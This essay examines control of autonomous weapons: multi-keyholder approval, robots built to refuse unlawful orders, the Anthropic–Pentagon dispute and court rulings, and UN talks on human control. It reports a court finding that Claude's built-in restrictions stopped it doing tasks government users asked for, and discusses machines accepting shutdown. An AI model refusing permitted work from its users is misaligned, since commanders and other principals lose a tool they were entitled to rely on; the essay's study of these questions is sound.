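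These figures no longer hold if one leader appoints all five keyholders and can dismiss them, because they will then tend to agree. Amodei suggests that oversight of such weapons might involve branches of government other than the executive. A judge and members of the legislature could hold some of the keys, at least for any use inside the country, where there is less reason to hurry than in missile defence.

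**Dispersed command** keeps decisions with many local officers, who can refuse orders as soldiers do now. It suits small units, but it does little against a local officer who wants to commit a crime. If Calley had commanded ten obedient robots at My Lai, he would not have needed any soldier to agree to shoot. This is a reason to combine dispersed command with machines that refuse some orders and report them.

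### One model, one answer

Soldiers given the same order may respond differently, as at Kafr Qasim, but robots running a shared AI model would tend to respond the same way. If the 100 units in the earlier example were robots running one model with a 20% chance of refusing the order to fire on crowds, they would all refuse or all obey, so the leader would succeed 80% of the time instead of 0.6%. If the model had a 99% chance of refusing, the leader's chance would fall to 1%. A shared model would therefore have to refuse such orders far more reliably than any individual soldier to give the same protection.

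Machines that all refuse at once are also a military weakness. An enemy who learned what made the model refuse could quickly halt an entire army's machines, perhaps by putting a Red Cross marking on every truck. Using several models would help, although models from different makers tend to make similar mistakes.

Whoever writes a shared model's rules has a great deal of power over the army that uses it. If the government writes them, it could leave out bans on orders it wants to give. If a private company writes them, an unelected executive decides what an elected government's weapons will do. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to seize power. Rules set by legislation would have more legitimacy than rules written by the government or a company, but a legislature may take years to pass them.

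### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in March 2025 under the company's rules for government customers. In September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises a court filing by Anthropic, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to drop those too.

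Anthropic refused, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the restriction on weapons. First, current AI models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. Second, such weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement of professional soldiers, and the oversight they need doesn't exist yet. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become vital to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to work together on making them more reliable.

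Michael Horowitz supports the reliability argument. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he says Anthropic is probably right about the limits of large language models in autonomous weapons. He adds that the Pentagon wasn't using them that way or talking about doing so, and calls the dispute needless.

Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*, report that the Pentagon also denied wanting weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier decide, and a spokesman said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. When the CBS interviewer put it to Amodei that Boeing doesn't tell the air force where to fly, he answered that generals understand aircraft much better than they understand AI, which is newer and changes faster, and that the Pentagon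 could buy from another company. He also agreed that a private company and the Pentagon shouldn't settle such questions between themselves in the long run, and said that Congress should.

The government's practical case is stronger than its comparison with aircraft makers suggests. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that a court found restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Anthropic and the government had also disagreed about whether their contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know beforehand what it will do. An unexpected refusal could get people killed, even if the rule behind it was sensible.

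A promise to do only what is lawful depends on who interprets the law. Toropin and O'Brien note that in early 2025 Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force without explanation, and said he didn't want lawyers who act as "roadblocks". Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's decision as a sign that it was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. It also notes that a competitor, OpenAI, quickly signed a deal that allowed any lawful use.

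In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the laws are worded differently. The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that this didn't describe a company openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

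The second law covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motive. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". It rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

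Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect the government from hostile acts such as sabotage, and that the ruling would let a defence secretary threaten any contractor whose terms he disliked. At a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Her objection to the designation has some force, because the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without labelling Anthropic a security risk. But the majority had reason to see a problem in the product itself. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out in May that the model the military would need in three months would be totally different from the current one, so the military couldn't test Claude once and rely on the result.

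On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). As long as the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

Neither court decided whether a weapon should be able to refuse an order. Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses even where they were legal, so the dispute wasn't really about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. A soldier has no right to refuse lawful orders, and neither would law-following AI. Someone can therefore believe that military AI should refuse to shoot prisoners and still side with the Pentagon on whether a supplier may add its own rules.

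### Accepting shutdown

Anthropic's restrictions limited what a customer could do with its model. A rule that a model must always accept shutdown addresses a different danger, that the model will act against people's wishes. The two kinds of rule are compatible, because a model ordered to kill prisoners can refuse by stopping and still accept shutdown.

But a machine that accepts shutdown can't protect anyone from a determined leader by itself. The leader can switch it off and use one that obeys, much as the Chinese authorities replaced General Xu. They needed another general who was willing to go ahead, whereas a single engineer might be able to change a model's rules in an hour. Several people should therefore have to approve any change to those rules, just as they should for a launch.

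### Who is left to refuse

Neither a soldier-like robot nor a centrally controlled drone will refuse an order unless somebody has built it to, but the two differ in how many people a government needs to carry out an unlawful order. A government that wants 1,000 robots, each commanded by its own lieutenant, to fire on a crowd needs 1,000 lieutenants to go along with it. To use 1,000 drones run from a command post, it needs only a few officers, whom it can choose for their loyalty.

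The lieutenants' advantage disappears if headquarters can take over their robots by radio or change what the robots do with a software update. An army could prevent this with a lock that lets headquarters stop any robot but not start one without its lieutenant. Headquarters could then enforce a ceasefire, but it couldn't start a robot whose lieutenant refused. The lock would have to be in the hardware, or at least somewhere an ordinary update couldn't change it.

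A command post can't have a lieutenant for every drone, so it has a greater need for several keyholders and for machines built to reject certain orders. The easiest rule to justify would forbid attacks inside the country unless people outside the military chain of command had agreed. The drones could check their position without having to identify rebels, although someone who controlled the navigation signal might still give them a false location.

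## What states have agreed and where they disagree

No treaty requires a person to supervise an armed robot or several people to approve the launch of a drone fleet. Apart from the rules on mines, states have written no international law specifically for autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict applies to them, but governments disagree about whether that is enough. In September 2026, the UN expert group agreed on non-binding elements for a possible "instrument", a word that can mean anything from a treaty to a political declaration. In November, states agreed to spend another two years developing the instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

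### The measures for human control

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 set out in some detail what human control could involve. Under that draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons were lawful. States should provide it through measures that included these:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics.
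- Limit the scale of the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out autonomously.
- Ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- Make sure people can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.
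- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The rule on mission parameters protects the legal assessment people made before launch. A drone with orders to attack radars might learn in flight that trucks often park beside them. If it then started attacking trucks, nobody would have assessed whether those attacks were lawful.

The draft dealt with accountability separately. It said that states and individuals would remain responsible for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It also said that states should provide training and controls that operators can understand, test the weapons in realistic simulations, and work to prevent automation bias. States must also have a way to investigate possible violations, according to the draft.

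The chair circulated a new draft in July 2026. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft's requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But the draft no longer restricted their use to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC wanted that restriction back because other objects can stop being lawful targets. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time a weapon finds it.

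### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft looks like a compromise. Campaigners had asked for meaningful human control, while the United States preferred "appropriate human judgement". The draft used both nouns and let the human role vary with the circumstances. Stop Killer Robots kept asking for meaningful human control, and treated users' understanding of how a weapon functions as a key part of it.

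During the group's last week, the chair proposed changing the word order to "control and human judgment". A United Nations transcript records a long debate over this small change. Israel supported the new order because the old one could suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army uses.

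Pakistan objected that if "human" described only judgement, the text might suggest that a machine could control itself. It also thought judgement should come first, since people must decide what the law requires before they can make a weapon comply. Norway wanted to keep the emphasis on human control, but would accept the new order if the rest of the text made the human role clear. China preferred the old wording too, because it considered human control the core of the provision.

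States also disagreed about when people must exercise their judgement. The chair proposed that people could control a weapon directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that its expected effects would be lawful. Suppose an officer determines this at six in the morning and sends drones to search for radars until noon. At nine, a column of refugees stops beside one of the radars. Norway thought the proposal could be read to mean that an early decision like this one was enough, although the law of war requires attackers to take constant care and reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan worried that a decision made in good faith before launch could become a substitute for control.

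Ireland proposed that people must keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway answered that the proposal didn't require constant direct control, only that a person be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law required one.

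Norway's interpretation seems reasonable, and it would treat the two cases differently. An air-defence crew could set strict limits beforehand and let the system fire within them, because the crew would have only a few seconds, too little time for a new judgement. The officer with the six-hour search has time to reconsider, so she would need either a working link to the drones or a search short enough that her first judgement still held. The ICRC similarly held that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself.

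The final report uses the new order. Italy's delegate later described the control in it as something people exercise "directly or indirectly".

### What survived in the September report

According to another United Nations transcript, the chair suspended the meeting on the evening of 4 September and asked delegates to "stop the clock" and return at 7.30. Diplomats stop the clock so that a meeting can formally finish on time even if it runs past midnight. This probably explains why *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, dates the agreement to Saturday, 5 September.

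At a preparatory meeting the following week, delegates described what they had gained and lost. The comparison below draws on a United Nations transcript of that meeting and the records of the final debates.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Chain of command | Responsible, with a human assessing the law | In the draft of 3 September; nobody later listed it as lost |
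| Limits on targets, time and area | Included | Debated that week; nobody later listed them as lost |
| Limit on number of engagements | Included | Deleted in the chair's proposal; several states wanted it back |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without a human | Dropped |
| Deactivation | Included | Debated that week; nobody later listed it as lost |
| Weapons with effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition dropped |
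| Legal reviews | Before use and after major changes | Reviews after changes dropped |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law | States shall refrain | Dropped |
| Responsibility | Can't pass to a machine | Kept |

The report also dropped the July draft's references to predictability, reliability and traceability, and to the role of ethical considerations. It still covers bias in the weapons, and the chair said it requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. Norway said the report contained "some measures" for maintaining human control. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity because it mostly restated general principles without giving specific guidance to the people who develop and use these weapons.

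A United Nations transcript records the chair's explanation of one of the deletions on 3 September. Some states rejected the word "shall" in the paragraph on making and transferring weapons because it sounded like treaty language. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, so the chair removed the paragraph and left the issue for later negotiations.

Some states raised practical objections to the limit on changing mission parameters. Israel argued that a system could lawfully update itself within limits that people had set in advance. China thought the rule might require constant human control and rule out authorisation before launch. Turkey was still explaining how it interpreted the paragraph on the last evening, so the group may have dropped it only in the final hours. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the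 last minute.

As a good compromise on mission parameters, the rule could have let a weapon change its route or choose another radar inside its authorised area, while requiring a person to approve a new area or a new type of target. Turkey's interpretation came close to this, since it would have allowed autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised.

The deletions don't legalize anything. Panama stressed that nobody may interpret the report in a way that conflicts with existing law, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks. But a missing rule makes it harder to show that an army should have known better, especially when the old rule has no specific provision for software that changes itself.

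### The case for a treaty and the case against

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. According to the Cyprus Mail, about 100 countries supported binding rules by the November conference.

Austria wanted a treaty mainly because armies are adopting autonomous weapons quickly and, without common rules, each country might interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand added that a treaty would last and would set common standards. Norway also wanted a treaty, but would have accepted a mixture of prohibitions, regulations and non-binding guidelines.

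Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate said that existing law fully applied, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The last point is the weakest, because if every state sets its own standard of control, an army can call almost any arrangement compliant.

The United States was more positive about the group's work than Russia, though it too opposed a binding treaty. Its delegate wanted further work on how existing law applies to these weapons and on when armies should review modified ones. The US proposed a mandate of several years with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice. It had also insisted that the group's report describe the law accurately, since the participating states belong to different treaties. The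 proposals are useful, and experts who compare real procedures might settle some questions that diplomats can't, but the proposals could also delay binding rules for years.

Israel considers existing law sufficient. It described the measures for human control as practical tools that may help in some circumstances rather than duties, and wanted the text to say "where appropriate". Turkey said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. It joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report created no new obligations and did not require constant human control or the sharing of source code or training data. Because Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, it also did not want the report to make that treaty's rules binding on all states.

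China's position is harder to classify. It supports developing rules within the convention and wanted human control at the centre of the text, but it tried to remove several details that would have specified what that control requires. It found limits on duration and area too restrictive, called "responsible" a subjective term, and preferred to limit only the types of target. In September it asked for the next mandate to be one that everyone could accept, but did not say that it had to lead to a treaty.

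The ICRC and many campaigners want a treaty to go beyond existing law. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, partly because it doubts they could be used in realistic fighting without seriously endangering civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch supported the same ban but was willing to leave it for the treaty negotiations. It asked states to adopt the July draft as it was or in a stronger form.

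The claim that existing law is enough has some force, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already forbid most of the attacks people fear. A treaty that only repeated those rules would add little. But the September debate is good evidence that states disagree about what the rules require of an autonomous weapon. Governments might still dispute the meaning of a new treaty, though they would be arguing about a more specific rule, such as how long a weapon may search.

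### The November conference

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on the 21st. On the first day, Russia disputed the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led the conference to cancel some formal meetings.

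Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. A proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 had much wider support.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that openly favours a treaty, gives the clearest account of how that proposal shrank. By Friday afternoon, the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. It then became a protocol again, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.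 By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

The result gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument by consensus. According to Anews, the group can also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible.

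That is true, but Russia or the United States could still close it at the end of the two years. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to look elsewhere. States did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which they negotiated outside the convention after supporters failed to get comparable bans within it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined either treaty.

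Singapore objected to this route in September, saying that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most able to develop and use the weapons. A treaty without them could still bind its members, some of which make weapons, and could put pressure on other states, but it would do much less to restrain an army of Russian or American drones. The ICRC prefers to keep pressing all states. It points to a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Russia can't block the Assembly's resolutions, because the Assembly can vote by majority, but the resolutions aren't binding.

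### American policy

US policy is more specific than the UN elements about who must approve a weapon, though the Pentagon can change it without asking other countries. The main standard in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States told UN delegates in 2018 that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, because the right level depends on the weapon and its use. It also said that judgement doesn't require manual control, and that a commander can exercise it by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon.

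Most new US autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. Before the military fields the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, whether the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, whether it has worked in realistic tests, and whether its use would be lawful. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive all but the legal review.

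Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so the command post's missiles wouldn't need it if its officers chose the targets. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt only for certain kinds of defence against equipment. The lieutenant's robot fires at people, so it would need the review even though she is standing nearby with a switch. The radar-hunting drones would also need it, because they are used to attack rather than defend.

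NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that deadline passed by late September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. If the update narrowed the senior review, few other rules would require anyone at that level to look at an autonomous weapon before troops received it.

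The targeting doctrine that officers revised in April anticipates more autonomous systems, in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. This may still be consistent with the directive, because a commander who decides where and when to use such a system could be exercising appropriate judgement even if nobody approves the individual targets. The directive leaves the Pentagon much discretion over what counts as "appropriate".

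Congress could limit that freedom by statute, which would be harder to change than a directive. The Senate committee's defence bill would create a register of failures and ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, but neither provision would set a general standard of human control for conventional weapons.

### The robot and the command post

The lieutenant can meet most of the December measures easily. She is part of a chain of command, her robot covers one lane for twenty minutes, and she can switch it off. She could also limit it to five engagements before it needs her permission again. If the robot began guarding the next lane as well, it would be changing its mission parameters and would need her approval.

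Her problem is that the robot would target fighters, and the December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects. Read literally, that excludes people, so it would have ruled out her robot or at least required her to approve its shots. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would do so explicitly. Neither restriction appeared in the July draft, and after September the ICRC listed a ban on targeting people as unfinished work. The robot therefore probably fits the elements that states have agreed, as long as she can use it lawfully in that lane.

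The command post's drones, by contrast, attack radars and launchers, which are military objectives by nature, but its officers would struggle to limit the time, area and number of engagements without losing much of the advantage of a single large attack. An order to clear a whole region before morning could take many hours to carry out, and civilians could move during that time. Attacking one valley at a time would help, but only if the post had enough staff to assess each one.

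A limit on the number of engagements would restrict the post most if it applied to the whole network. Suppose states agreed that an autonomous weapon may carry out no more than ten engagements before a person authorises it again. If each of the post's 300 drones counts as a separate weapon, the limit has no effect, because each drone explodes on its first target. If the drones and the program that directs them count as one weapon, the officers must approve thirty batches of ten. The December draft's description covers a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons", which supports counting them together. But it includes no rule for where one system ends and another begins, and an army could try to avoid the limit by describing every drone as a separate system.

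Deactivating a weapon is also harder for the command post, since an enemy may jam the signal. The December draft allowed weapons that disable themselves, so drones that shut down when they lose contact could comply. China thought designers should build in such capabilities "as needed", which would let an army decide that a drone should finish its attack instead of shutting down.

The December draft contained no separate rule for centralised command, and none of the delegations that described the September report mentioned one. The required chain of command must be responsible, but it can be very short. One officer could direct ten thousand drones and meet that requirement, because it would be clear who was in charge. The draft also didn't limit the explosive power that one order may release or require a second person to approve a large attack.

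Negotiators could deal with part of this in the next two years without starting a new debate. The December draft already treated the number of engagements as one aspect of an operation's scale. Negotiators could add the total force that one approval releases, and count all the weapons that one program directs. Agreeing on who must approve a large attack would be harder, because governments would have to accept international rules on how they organise their own high command.
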